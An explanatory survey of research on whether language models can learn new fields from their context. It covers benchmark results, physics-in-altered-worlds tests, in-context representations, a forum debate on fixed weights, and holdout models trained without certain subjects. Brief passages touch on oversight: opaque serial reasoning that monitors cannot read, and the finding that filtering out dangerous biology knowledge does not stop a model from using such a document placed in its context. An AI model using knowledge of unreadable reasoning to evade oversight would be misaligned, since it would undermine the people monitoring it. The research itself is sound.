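Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these early 2026 scores don't describe the current frontier. GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor, however, so newer models don't always score higher. Discovery and simulation was the hardest category for every model, with an average score of 11.8 percent.

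Scores also varied widely within the categories. All ten models solved more than 29 percent of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40 percent. These texts resemble reference manuals, so a model mainly has to find the right provision and apply it. Most models solved fewer than 15 percent of the tasks on new mathematical formalisms. This gap is roughly what one would expect if models are better at applying stated rules than at building concepts on top of one another, although the two kinds of task may differ in other ways.

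Models also did worse with longer contexts. Most solved 25 to 35 percent of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens and 5 to 10 percent when it was over 32,000. More reasoning before the answer helped a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2 percent of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 23.7 percent at its highest.

### What all-or-nothing marking does

A CL-bench task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its *rubrics*, yes-or-no requirements written by the experts. Tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and its judgments were more than 90 percent accurate in a human check of 100 answers.

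This kind of marking produces low scores even for answers that are mostly right. Suppose a model has a 92 percent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. On a task with 17 rubrics, its chance of meeting them all is

$$0.92^{17}\approx 0.24$$

which is about GPT-5.1's overall score. Real rubrics aren't independent, because one misunderstanding can break several at once, so GPT-5.1's true rate per rubric could be well below 92 percent. But a score of 24 percent doesn't mean that the model failed to learn three-quarters of the material.

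In one task, the context listed the positions of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field, and the question was at what angle it had entered. GPT-5.2 gave the correct answer, 27.0 degrees, but failed the task because it didn't explain why it assumed the field pointed along a particular axis and didn't state the units of the positions. The physics was also standard, so the model only had to take the data and the instructions for presenting the answer from the context. *ContextGuard* (2026), which proposes making models check their own answers, makes the same general point about CL-bench, that a model can follow the main line of reasoning correctly and still fail on a few scattered requirements.

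One of the more serious failures involved documentation for the software of a fictional drone-delivery company. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material using a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out the airspace request that the documentation required and didn't specify which drone should fly or where. The response met two of the four rubrics.

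Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and one answer could have several. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55.3 percent ignored something in the context, 61.5 percent misused something in it and 35.3 percent broke a formatting instruction. Models with higher scores tended to ignore less, but the misuse rate stayed between 60 and 66 percent across all ten models. So the stronger models seem to have been better at noticing what the text contained, but their failures were about as likely as weaker models' failures to involve applying it wrongly.

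The requirements for a task are usually in the supplied text. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) traced 95.5 percent of the specification items it examined to the task or its context, most of them to explicit statements. The study also tested twelve methods of helping models with the material, and they improved little on giving a model the full context.

The companion test CL-bench Life uses everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activity instead of tidy documents. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 405 tasks in it. *CL-bench Life* (2026) reports that scores on the test don't correlate strongly with long-context ability, so a model that handles long texts well may still learn poorly from messy ones.

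CL-bench has no human baseline. The experts who wrote the contexts already know the answers, and Dou and colleagues left testing newcomers with equal study time to later work. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the gap to 100 percent comes from the models' weaknesses and how much comes from the marking.

### Physics with different laws

Most CL-bench tasks provide the rules. In the July 2026 study *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang asked models to work out the rules from observations of worlds where ordinary physics fails. Developers of holdout models approach the same problem by removing a subject from the training data, whereas Zhang's models knew real physics very well and had to set it aside.

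Each trial had four stages:

1. The model read ten or twelve observations in everyday language and proposed rules to explain them.
2. It rewrote its rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. It used the rewritten rules to predict what would happen in new situations.
4. It reviewed its earlier answers for mistakes.

Every stage ran in a fresh session, and the model received only the final text it had written in earlier stages. Any findings it left out of that text were lost. In the first stage, it also couldn't use certain words, such as "acceleration" and "energy", that might have let it recite a textbook law.

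In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity ($F=mv$) instead of mass times acceleration. A block moves at full speed the instant someone starts to pull it and stops the instant they let go. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster, smoke and flame naturally rise, and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 percent per second, such as the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top or the radius of an orbit.

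Three models made five attempts at each world. To pass, an attempt had to succeed in each of the first three stages, and in the first two worlds the set of rules also had to be well organised.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F=mv$ | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

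The first row understates what the models learned. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five of its $F=mv$ trials, but three of those trials failed because the rules were repetitive or poorly organised. Judged on content alone, 9 of the 15 trials would pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more seriously, reintroducing the familiar law $F=ma$ in four of its five trials even though the observations contradicted it.

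Aristotle's mechanics appears many times in models' training data, nearly always as an example of a mistake. Most of the failures on this task came from models using modern physics instead. Some of the marking looks harsh, however. When asked about a feather in a chamber with no air, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that it would fall straight down, and this was marked wrong because Aristotle held that a vacuum cannot exist. It's not clear how a reader could infer that view from the dozen supplied remarks about carts, candles and honey.

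Decay World gave the clearest result. Of the 60 numerical predictions the models made there, 37 were correct, and the other 23 had the right direction of change but the wrong amount.

One of the questions was about a flywheel spinning at 200 radians per second, and asked how fast it would be spinning after 100 seconds. The spin rate loses 1 percent each second, so the answer is

$$200\times 0.99^{100}\approx 73$$

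The most common kind of slip was to treat energy as the thing that decays, although no observation mentioned it. In standard physics, the energy of a spinning wheel is proportional to the square of its spin rate. If the energy lost 1 percent per second, the spin rate would lose only about half a percent, and a model reasoning this way would answer

$$200\times\sqrt{0.99^{100}}\approx 121$$

Both answers have the wheel slowing down, so both would pass a test that checked only the direction of change. The observations rule out the second answer, because they include a top whose spin falls from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, a loss of 1 percent per second. But by the prediction stage the model no longer had the observations, only its own version of the rules.

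Four of the eight failures in the first stage of Decay World came from missing that all systems share one rate. The observations give figures for a spring, a cup of water and a top, but only descriptions for pendulums and orbits. A model that didn't extend the rate to orbits had missed the simplest rule, but hadn't contradicted any number it had seen. The score of 0 out of 15 also leaves out 37 correct predictions, because a trial passed only with acceptable rules, four correct numbers and a correct answer to a fifth question. The only trial to get all its predictions right, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already failed on its rules.

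The models were poor at spotting their own errors. In their final reviews of trials that contained a mistake, they wrongly reported none in 5 of 6 cases for $F=mv$, 7 of 9 for Aristotle and 10 of 15 for Decay World. Zhang acknowledges that five attempts per model are too few to rank the three models. But the 23 wrong amounts came from a larger set of predictions, and they are good evidence that a model can describe an unfamiliar world correctly and still calculate with the physics it learned in training.

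### Maps that form in context and then go unused

Experiments on the internal states of smaller models suggest one reason a model might pick up a structure and then fail to use it. Park, Lee and colleagues, in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2024), assigned unrelated words to the points of a grid, took a random walk between neighbouring points, and gave the model only the resulting list of words. As the list grew, the model's internal states for the words came to match the grid, so that words from neighbouring points ended up close together.

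One can measure this with the Dirichlet energy

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$ at some layer, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. Researchers divide $E$ by the same sum over all pairs of words. If the ratio falls as the model reads, neighbours are moving together relative to everything else.

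In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, then tested whether the models could use the map. In one experiment, the models only had to name a word that could come next in the walk. They did this reliably when continuing a walk in their own half-finished reply. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new reply, even though their internal map was at least as accurate. The two situations differed only in an instruction and a few formatting tokens.

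A second experiment added several pairs of words after the walk. The pairs followed a rule, such as "move two steps down", which the model had to infer and apply to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the models were right about 40 percent of the time. For a two-step rule, that is far better than the roughly 6 percent expected from picking one of the 16 words at random. For a one-step rule, it is only slightly better than the 33 percent expected from naming any word that had appeared next to the given one.

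Some of the models scored above 75 percent when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. In the original version, the models' representations of the words in the example pairs reflected the grid less faithfully than their representations of the same words in the walk. This suggests that the map hadn't carried over to the example pairs, where the models needed it. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert".

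GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Given the coordinates, Gemini 2.5 made almost no mistakes. So for these models too, the hard part was working out a usable map from the walk.

Solved examples can get models to use the representations they build from context, so "inert" is too strong as a general description. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, with different words on the grid, so a model couldn't copy an answer from one to another. Accuracy improved in all nine models tested, and it improved even when the examples used grids of a different shape.

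The examples changed where the map was in the model's internal state, but didn't make it more accurate. A *probe*, a simple readout trained to recover the grid from the internal state, worked equally well with or without the examples. When the researchers erased the map, the right answer lost more of its probability if the model had seen solved examples, which is evidence that the examples led the model to rely on the map more. Matsutani and colleagues note that this explains only part of the gain, and that shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely words also contributed.

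This makes the failure look less like a fixed limit of the network. But it doesn't help much with a new theory, because someone who supplies one usually can't also supply 32 similar theories with worked solutions.

### Reading a fact compared with training on it

Instead of putting new material in the context, one can fine-tune the model on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same invented facts, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024.

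One set of facts, from earlier research, described fictional celebrities in a fixed order. For example, the model might be trained on the statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" and then asked who directed that film. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero on such reversed questions. The same model was almost perfect when it was given all the facts in its context instead.

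The gap is real, but its size is partly due to the test's design. The test offered four names, so guessing would have scored about 25 percent. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always favored celebrities whose names had ended a training sentence, and they were never the correct answer.

Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on nonsense comparisons, where a model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. The advantage was larger on syllogisms, where the model should conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning scored somewhat above chance on syllogisms, perhaps because word association happens to give the right answer for some types.

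In the most demanding test, Lampinen and colleagues took a system of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the words with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". In-context learning still outperformed fine-tuning overall, but by a smaller margin. The fine-tuned model could now answer some reversed questions, probably because other facts in the system implied the answers.

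Neither method did well on categories for which the text gave only the larger group they belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that group's properties, and reading the material in context barely helped. The models also performed worse as the text grew, so for the largest document sets the researchers included only about an eighth of the documents in context.

In a preliminary experiment, models had to learn a procedure instead of a set of facts. The researchers invented "derivatoids", a set of rules for transforming expressions that resembles taking derivatives in calculus, and tested the models on combinations of rules that weren't in the examples. Learning from context again worked better, especially when there were few examples.

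Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods. They put the training documents in a model's context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, and fine-tuned on the original documents plus this new text. Fine-tuning now generalised much better and beat in-context learning in many of the tests. The model had worked out the reversed facts by reading the documents in context, and the weights could store those facts once the training text stated them.

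## The argument that fixed weights cannot grasp a new field

Lampinen and colleagues got many of their best results by letting a model work out conclusions in context and then training those conclusions into its weights. In a March 2026 forum post and the discussion below it, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model can't skip the training step when the subject is really new. He thinks a model with fixed weights can pick up unfamiliar information from its context but can't come to understand an unfamiliar field there, however much it reads or writes.

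### Linear algebra for a model that has never met it

Byrnes's main thought experiment starts with a model whose training text contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. The model then gets one or many linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes strongly predicts that it can't answer tricky questions that the books don't answer, or extend the subject. He thinks it would do no better with the notes that Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann made in the nineteenth century while they were inventing parts of linear algebra.

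Byrnes's reason is that almost any sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept to another. For example, one textbook says that performing a row operation on a matrix has the same effect as multiplying it by an elementary matrix. A reader who knows none of these terms can look up "row operation", but the definition will be about matrices too. A human student starts out in the same position, but her brain changes over weeks of study, and the sentence and her own notes begin to make sense. He says that if she could send those notes back to herself before the course, they wouldn't help her much.

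Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The concepts of a field depend on one another, so a reader has to form some of them before others.
2. If a concept is missing from a frozen model's weights, the model has to form it during a forward pass.
3. A forward pass allows a limited number of successive steps, fewer than a field like linear algebra needs.
4. Anything the model writes is just more context, so the next pass has the same problem.
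5. The model therefore never understands the material well enough to write a useful next token.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes made his prediction, and talkie and LittleLearner, two models trained on restricted text, provide only a partial test of it. As indirect evidence, Byrnes pointed to the billions of dollars a year that AI companies spend on training data. That spending makes sense if models depend on concepts from training, but it makes just as much sense if training is a cheaper way to teach a concept than context is.

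He also mentioned reports from people doing very original work that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Zhang's physics experiments, published a few months later, are better evidence, since Gemini 3.1 Pro kept returning to $F=ma$ in a world where it was false. However, those models had to overcome a competing theory they had already learned, which a model ignorant of linear algebra wouldn't have to do.

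### A hundred years in a sealed data centre

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Byrnes, Amodei has also mused that longer contexts might be enough to give such a country continual learning. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which a country of actual geniuses is sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years with a virtual world to live in. When the country is reopened, it has entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doesn't expect this of language models with fixed weights and enormous contexts, because if they can't understand a new science from a textbook, they are unlikely to develop one themselves.

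He allows that models might keep up with the human geniuses for one minute, because people can't form many new concepts in a minute either. His claim is about learning that builds on itself over years. He says no system of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old grows into a 35-year-old expert. He also says no context can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5, but that comparison is weaker because the two networks also differ in size and design.

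### Three concepts on their way up the layers

The claim about successive steps comes from the way a transformer moves information. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the list of numbers that represents token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_i^{(\ell)}=F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for that layer's attention and feed-forward steps. Everything on the right comes from the layer below, at the same position or an earlier one. So what the network works out for token 12 at layer 7 can affect token 72 from layer 8 upwards, but never at layer 4.

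In a simplified example, the network has four layers and the textbook has three lines. The lines explain what a matrix is, how to multiply a vector by a matrix, and that an eigenvector is a vector that becomes a multiple of itself when multiplied by the matrix. A question about eigenvectors follows. We assume that a layer can form a concept only from concepts that lower layers have already formed. The table shows which concepts the network has at the end of each line.

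| After layer | Line on matrices | Line on multiplication | Line on eigenvectors | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | matrix | nothing yet | nothing yet | nothing yet |
| 2 | matrix | multiplication | nothing yet | nothing yet |
| 3 | matrix | multiplication | eigenvector | nothing yet |
| 4 | matrix | multiplication | eigenvector | uses eigenvector |

With only three layers, the network would form the concept of an eigenvector but have no layer left to apply it to the question. A second copy of the textbook wouldn't help, because the network processes both copies side by side and each starts at layer 1. A longer text gives each layer more to work with but doesn't add layers. A model that learned linear algebra in training avoids the problem, since its weights can supply the concept when it reads the word "eigenvector".

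The rate of one concept per layer is made up for the example, and nobody knows the real rate. In Gao and Gao's models, the middle layers recorded the class of each example sentence and the upper layers used it, so a single unfamiliar label took up a large share of the layers. This gives Byrnes's argument some support. But a layer can work on many unrelated concepts at once, so only the longest chain of dependent concepts counts toward the depth required. Byrnes says that the chain in linear algebra is too long for a forward pass, but he doesn't say how long it is or how many layers each link takes.

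Even the number of steps in a pass depends partly on definition, since an attention operation can count as one step or several. In *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses a measure from Google DeepMind that estimates how much successive computation a network can do without writing anything down. Redwood wants companies to disclose such figures because people can't read reasoning that stays inside the network.

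### How many learning steps fit in one pass

One commenter suggested a sharper version of the argument, that a network with $D$ layers can carry out at most on the order of $D$ steps of gradient descent per pass, however long its context. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer of linear attention performed one step. Imitating a more powerful learner takes more layers per step. One known construction uses $(2N+4)L$ layers to simulate $L$ steps of training an $N$-layer network. For a two-layer network that is eight layers per step, so a stack of 96 layers, like GPT-3's, would have room for 12 steps, whereas Byrnes has in mind learners that change over millions of steps.

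But not every learning algorithm needs as many steps as gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* reports that the layers of trained transformers closely matched a faster procedure, Iterative Newton's Method, with each middle layer doing about three iterations. In the earlier puzzle, where the rule was to double the input, each step of gradient descent halved the error. A Newton iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains. Starting from one half, the fractions are

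$$\tfrac12,\quad \tfrac14,\quad \tfrac1{16},\quad \tfrac1{256}$$

Gradient descent needs eight steps to reduce the error to 1/256. Newton's method, starting from an error of one half, gets there in three iterations, or about one layer's work, and twelve iterations would match 4,096 gradient steps. So gradient descent is limited to about $D$ steps, but that doesn't cap how much a network can learn in a pass.

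This shortcut depends on the simple form of linear regression, which is an unusually easy problem. A commenter called mishka pointed to shortcuts for harder problems. Developers can train a separate network to read a document and produce a small change to a language model's weights, with roughly the same result as thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Byrnes replied that this isn't what he means by "real" continual learning, which has to be able to build new knowledge without a fixed limit. The method also changes the language model's weights, so it isn't a counterexample to his claim about context.

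A result from complexity theory also shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve, in a single pass, only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input size, each checking whether enough of its inputs are on. The result assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision and that the number of layers stays the same while inputs grow without limit. It rules out a particular problem only if that problem lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which for many natural problems is a conjecture.

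Merrill and Sabharwal point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that real contexts don't grow without limit. They show that letting the number of layers grow very slowly, with the logarithm of the longest context, is enough to solve two important problems that a fixed number of layers probably can't handle at every length. One amounts to keeping track of a changing state, such as the ball's position in a shell game as the cups are swapped.

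A network can follow eight swaps in three rounds rather than eight successive steps. In the first round it combines the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time. That leaves four rearrangements, which the next two rounds reduce to two and then one. A million swaps would take about 20 rounds, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. The theorem on fixed depth therefore doesn't rule out a network of ordinary depth solving such problems at any length it will meet in use.

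Some problems don't seem to allow this trick. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* calls them "inherently serial" and gives mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making as examples. When many billiard balls collide, one generally can't work out the hundredth collision without first working out the earlier ones. Byrnes's limit applies if learning a new field is like this, but a fairly shallow network might be enough if it is more like the shell game. Nobody has proved which it is, partly because there is no formal definition of understanding a field.

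### What writing things down changes

The fullest reply to Byrnes came from a commenter named Alex, who pointed out that a model can spread its learning over many passes. The model can output the results of its last layer as text, which its first layer then takes as input on the next pass. With $T$ written tokens, the longest chain of steps can grow from about $D$, the number of layers, to about $T\times D$. A 96-layer network that writes 10,000 tokens could therefore chain nearly a million steps.

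Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, proved that this helps with learning in at least one simple setting. They studied a one-layer linear transformer that has to recover the hidden weights of a linear function from examples. Without a chain of thought, it can carry out only one step of gradient descent and misses the answer. With one, it can learn to take many steps, each time applying the same rule to the estimate it has just produced. In the doubling puzzle, each further step needed another layer. With a chain of thought, a single layer could take them all without changing its own weights, writing down 1, then 1.5, then 1.75 and so on towards the correct value of 2.

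The transformer that Huang and colleagues studied passes on its estimate as exact numbers, whereas a language model reasoning in writing has to choose a token. GPT-3 chose from about 50,000 tokens, so each one carries at most about 16 bits, far less than the list of 12,288 numbers it came from. The rest of what the top layers worked out stays in the upper part of the cache. A model can spread a complicated thought over many tokens, but only if it can put the thought into words.

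Byrnes agrees that written tokens lengthen the chain. With enough of them, he notes, a language model could emulate any computer, but it could do so without understanding what the computer was doing. He considers this ability irrelevant in practice. The model's notes only make the textbook longer, he says, and the model reads it "with fresh eyes" on every pass. If the textbook already says that you can think of a matrix as a linear transformation, repeating it won't help. His answer would be the same for any number of passes.

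This reply works against notes that repeat the textbook, but notes can also contain results that no textbook has. Suppose the question is whether $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The model looks up how to multiply and writes that the product is $(3,3)$. The next pass only has to identify $(3,3)$ as three times $(1,1)$, which takes no knowledge of matrices. A model can therefore follow a chain of reasoning much longer than its stack of layers, even though each pass begins at layer 1.

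In an exercise like this, however, the definition specifies what to calculate. Someone extending the subject has to decide which calculation is worth doing, and a person who doesn't understand the material will mostly choose badly. Byrnes's argument is much more convincing here. The model can reason in writing about what to try, but if it is confused, its reasoning will probably be confused too. We would need experiments to find out whether the confusion would persist or gradually clear up over thousands of passes, because we can't infer this from the number of layers.

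### The cache as a stand-in for changed weights

Alex also argued that the key-value cache can do the job of changed weights. When a model predicts the next token, it makes little difference whether a concept comes from the weights or from a cached result. For example, a model might work out what a matrix is and write a good explanation. The state cached at the final full stop could then contain a rich representation of the concept, which the model could use when processing later tokens.

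Other participants asked how much information the lower layers of the cache could hold. At the first layer, the stored keys and values depend only on each word and its position, so they contain nothing the model has learned from the text. The results of deeper processing are stored in the upper layers' entries, which only the upper layers of later passes can use. Alex accepted this description but thought models might manage anyway, because a well-chosen explanation could make a concept available at a fairly low layer.

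So "fresh eyes" is only partly right. In the four-layer example, later tokens don't have to work out again what an eigenvector is, because layer 4 can fetch the finished concept from the cache. But the concept only becomes available at layer 4, so no layers remain to build another concept on it. To do that, the model would first need a simpler description that lower layers could turn into the same concept.

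Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) filled the cache differently in *Cartridges*. They kept the language model's weights fixed and trained a small cache for a set of documents by adjusting the stored keys and values directly. The trained cache maintained the quality of the model's answers, and its much smaller size let the system handle 26 times as much work in the same time.

Training can put information into the lowest layers of a cache that a forward pass couldn't have put there, and the frozen network can still use it. This supports Alex's view of what a cache can hold. It also partly supports Byrnes, because the researchers filled the cache by gradient descent rather than by having the model read. The cache also only had to stand in for documents, which is less demanding than supporting new theory.

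### Teaching a model to explain things to itself

Byrnes claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors, within a single forward pass, to a model that had never seen linear algebra. But few textbooks have been written to suit a language model's early layers. Alex replied that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, could teach it to write explanations that suit it. The model might learn to find analogies with things it already knows, write several explanations of the same idea, and notice when one isn't working and look at another. Another commenter added that as training tasks get longer, models have more to gain from learning during the task.

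Byrnes's claim that no text at all could do the job is a very strong one. For a grid of numbers with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, one can say that a pair $(x,y)$, not both zero, is an eigenvector if

$$(ax+by,\;cx+dy)$$

is a multiple of $(x,y)$. This takes only school arithmetic and uses neither "matrix" nor "matrix multiplication", so the order of concepts in a textbook isn't the only possible one. Of course, a reader who has learned this rule doesn't yet know why anyone cares about eigenvectors or how they relate to determinants and rank. And one can't unpack every concept like this, because the descriptions quickly become enormous. If each concept used two earlier ones, unpacking 20 levels would produce about a million pieces.

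Byrnes also extended his claim to reinforcement learning. He says the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it for that many steps and change its weights. This argument applies most directly to attempts to imitate another learner. It is close to circular as an objection to Alex's proposal, because Alex doubts that a model has to reproduce such an algorithm to learn. Alex admitted that current models are bad at this kind of learning, that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it, and that AI may need more deliberate methods. But humans succeeded in inventing linear algebra through a process that was also messy and inefficient.

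When asked, Byrnes agreed that a network carrying a very large internal state from token to token could in principle do what he says transformers can't. A state of a billion numbers could serve as a billion weights, and the network's fixed rule could update them just as training does. But he doesn't believe training would ever find such a rule, and he expects that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary learning. His claim is therefore about what is practical, and fixed weights don't by themselves rule out learning. In ordinary training, too, the gradient descent program stays fixed, and all the learning is in the numbers it updates.

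At least one existing design avoids the limit on successive steps. *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes the Huginn model, which runs the same block of layers several times for each token. If it makes up to 10 rounds but has only five places in its cache, round 6 overwrites the result of round 1. The next token, in its own round 1, then reads the previous token's result from round 6. Each token can therefore continue the computation from a late stage of the previous token's, and this chain grows with the length of the text without passing through written words. Such a model may or may not learn new fields any better, but the argument from a fixed number of layers doesn't apply to it.

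### How many new concepts research needs

Alex's last reply is that even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, a model could automate most AI research without ever learning a field as foreign to it as linear algebra would be. AI research already has well-developed theories of statistics, computation and machine learning, and Alex thinks plenty of useful work remains that needs hardly any new concepts.

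Byrnes disagrees less than one might expect. He thinks that today's models can complete software tasks that take a person eight hours without learning anything new. He imagines someone who has read 2 billion lines of code, about 100 years of reading day and night, and who could do a day's programming by recombining familiar ideas. He also warns readers not to conclude from his post that language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence. He does cite an impression among mathematicians that models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks, but he wrote before most of the AI-generated proofs of 2026.

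*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. According to the paper, a replacement is desirable because updating a model's weights during use usually makes it forget earlier skills or changes very little. Samuel Knoche thinks models could probably automate much white-collar work without learning in their weights, because they already know so much and can manage large contexts and external notes. He also suspects that weight-based learning may not be far off and could speed up progress. Neither view conflicts with Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra, since most office work doesn't require inventing a new branch of mathematics.

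### Who has moved

During the discussion, Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" in jumping between different claims, and he separated them. One is that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating a learner. Another, which underlies the linear algebra case, is that a model can't use a large set of connected new concepts fluently unless nearly all of them are in its weights. He still held both claims. He also believes that a closed group of language models couldn't invent useful concepts and then train them into their own weights. When a reader challenged this by pointing to a new AI system for mathematics, Byrnes declined to argue further and said that time would tell.

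Alex still found it plausible that the right explanation could teach a near-future model linear algebra, "though perhaps a bit less now." Another participant was convinced by the argument about the limited number of successive steps.

One longtime advocate of the view that learning in context isn't enough still holds it, but says that relying on it made his predictions about AI worse. He now leans towards betting that small changes to current methods, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning, will be enough for continual learning. Even if they are, Byrnes could still be right about fixed weights, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

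## Experiments on models kept ignorant of a subject

Nobody can test Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra on an ordinary language model, because it will have learned linear algebra in training. Most tests with "new" material have a milder version of this problem, because the training text is too large for anyone to be sure it contained nothing very similar.

A *holdout model* gives a cleaner test. Its developers train it from scratch on text that leaves out a chosen subject or period. If the model later uses the missing material correctly, it must have got that material from the context or worked it out from other things it learned. Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't remove later knowledge from its weights.

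### Deciding what to leave out

The simplest way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to train it only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. This method doesn't exclude older subjects. Talkie's training text very likely contains some linear algebra, for example, because Cayley and Grassmann worked in the nineteenth century.

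Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, instead used the school curriculum to decide what to leave out. They filtered a collection of educational web pages down to 88 billion tokens, aiming to remove everything that American schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are about eleven, and trained a model with 5 billion weights on the rest. When they asked what Schrödinger's cat is, the model answered "a cat with two faces".

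The third approach removes a single topic from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that might help someone build a weapon and kept nearly everything else.

Some of the excluded material usually gets into the training data, because old books can have modern introductions and catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the 13-billion-weight version has learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks matter a lot when testing whether talkie can predict history, but less when testing whether it can program, since an editor's notes to an old novel are unlikely to contain code.

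Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to rate talkie's replies and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave it some modern habits. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-weight version wrote in listicles.

Developers can look for leaks but can't prove there are none. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A wrong answer is weaker evidence of a clean training set, because a model can fail to recall something in its training text. Li and colleagues searched their filtered text for 126 technical phrases from higher grades, such as "kinetic energy", and found at least one in only 0.09 percent of passages.

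A holdout model's failures need checking too, because the model may just be weak. All three teams therefore trained a comparison model with the same design on unfiltered or modern text. Levine and colleagues call talkie's comparison model the "modern twin".

### Missing facts, supplied on the page

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know whether a model with public weights, which anyone can modify, would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the removed topic, and their general abilities were not noticeably worse.

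The researchers then supplied the missing knowledge in the context. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When the abstract came before the question, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well.

So a gap in training doesn't stop a model from using text that it has just read. This means filtering can't protect against a search tool that puts a dangerous document into the context. But the test was deliberately easy, because Claude was told to write questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract. Answering them is tracking information, in the terms used earlier, and the filtered models probably already had the general concepts that the abstracts relied on, such as genes and viruses.

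Restoring the knowledge to the weights was harder than supplying it in the context. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topic, and the models were still substantially resistant to relearning it. A single abstract in the context was enough for a model to answer a question about that abstract. The fine-tuned models had a harder test, though, because they had to answer from memory.

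### Python for a model from 1930

Programming in Python is further from anything in talkie's training text, which predates the digital computer. Levine and colleagues put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context and asked for new ones to solve problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises that software can mark. A model counted as solving a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts succeeded.

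This is a generous rule. If a model has probability $p$ of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the problem at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

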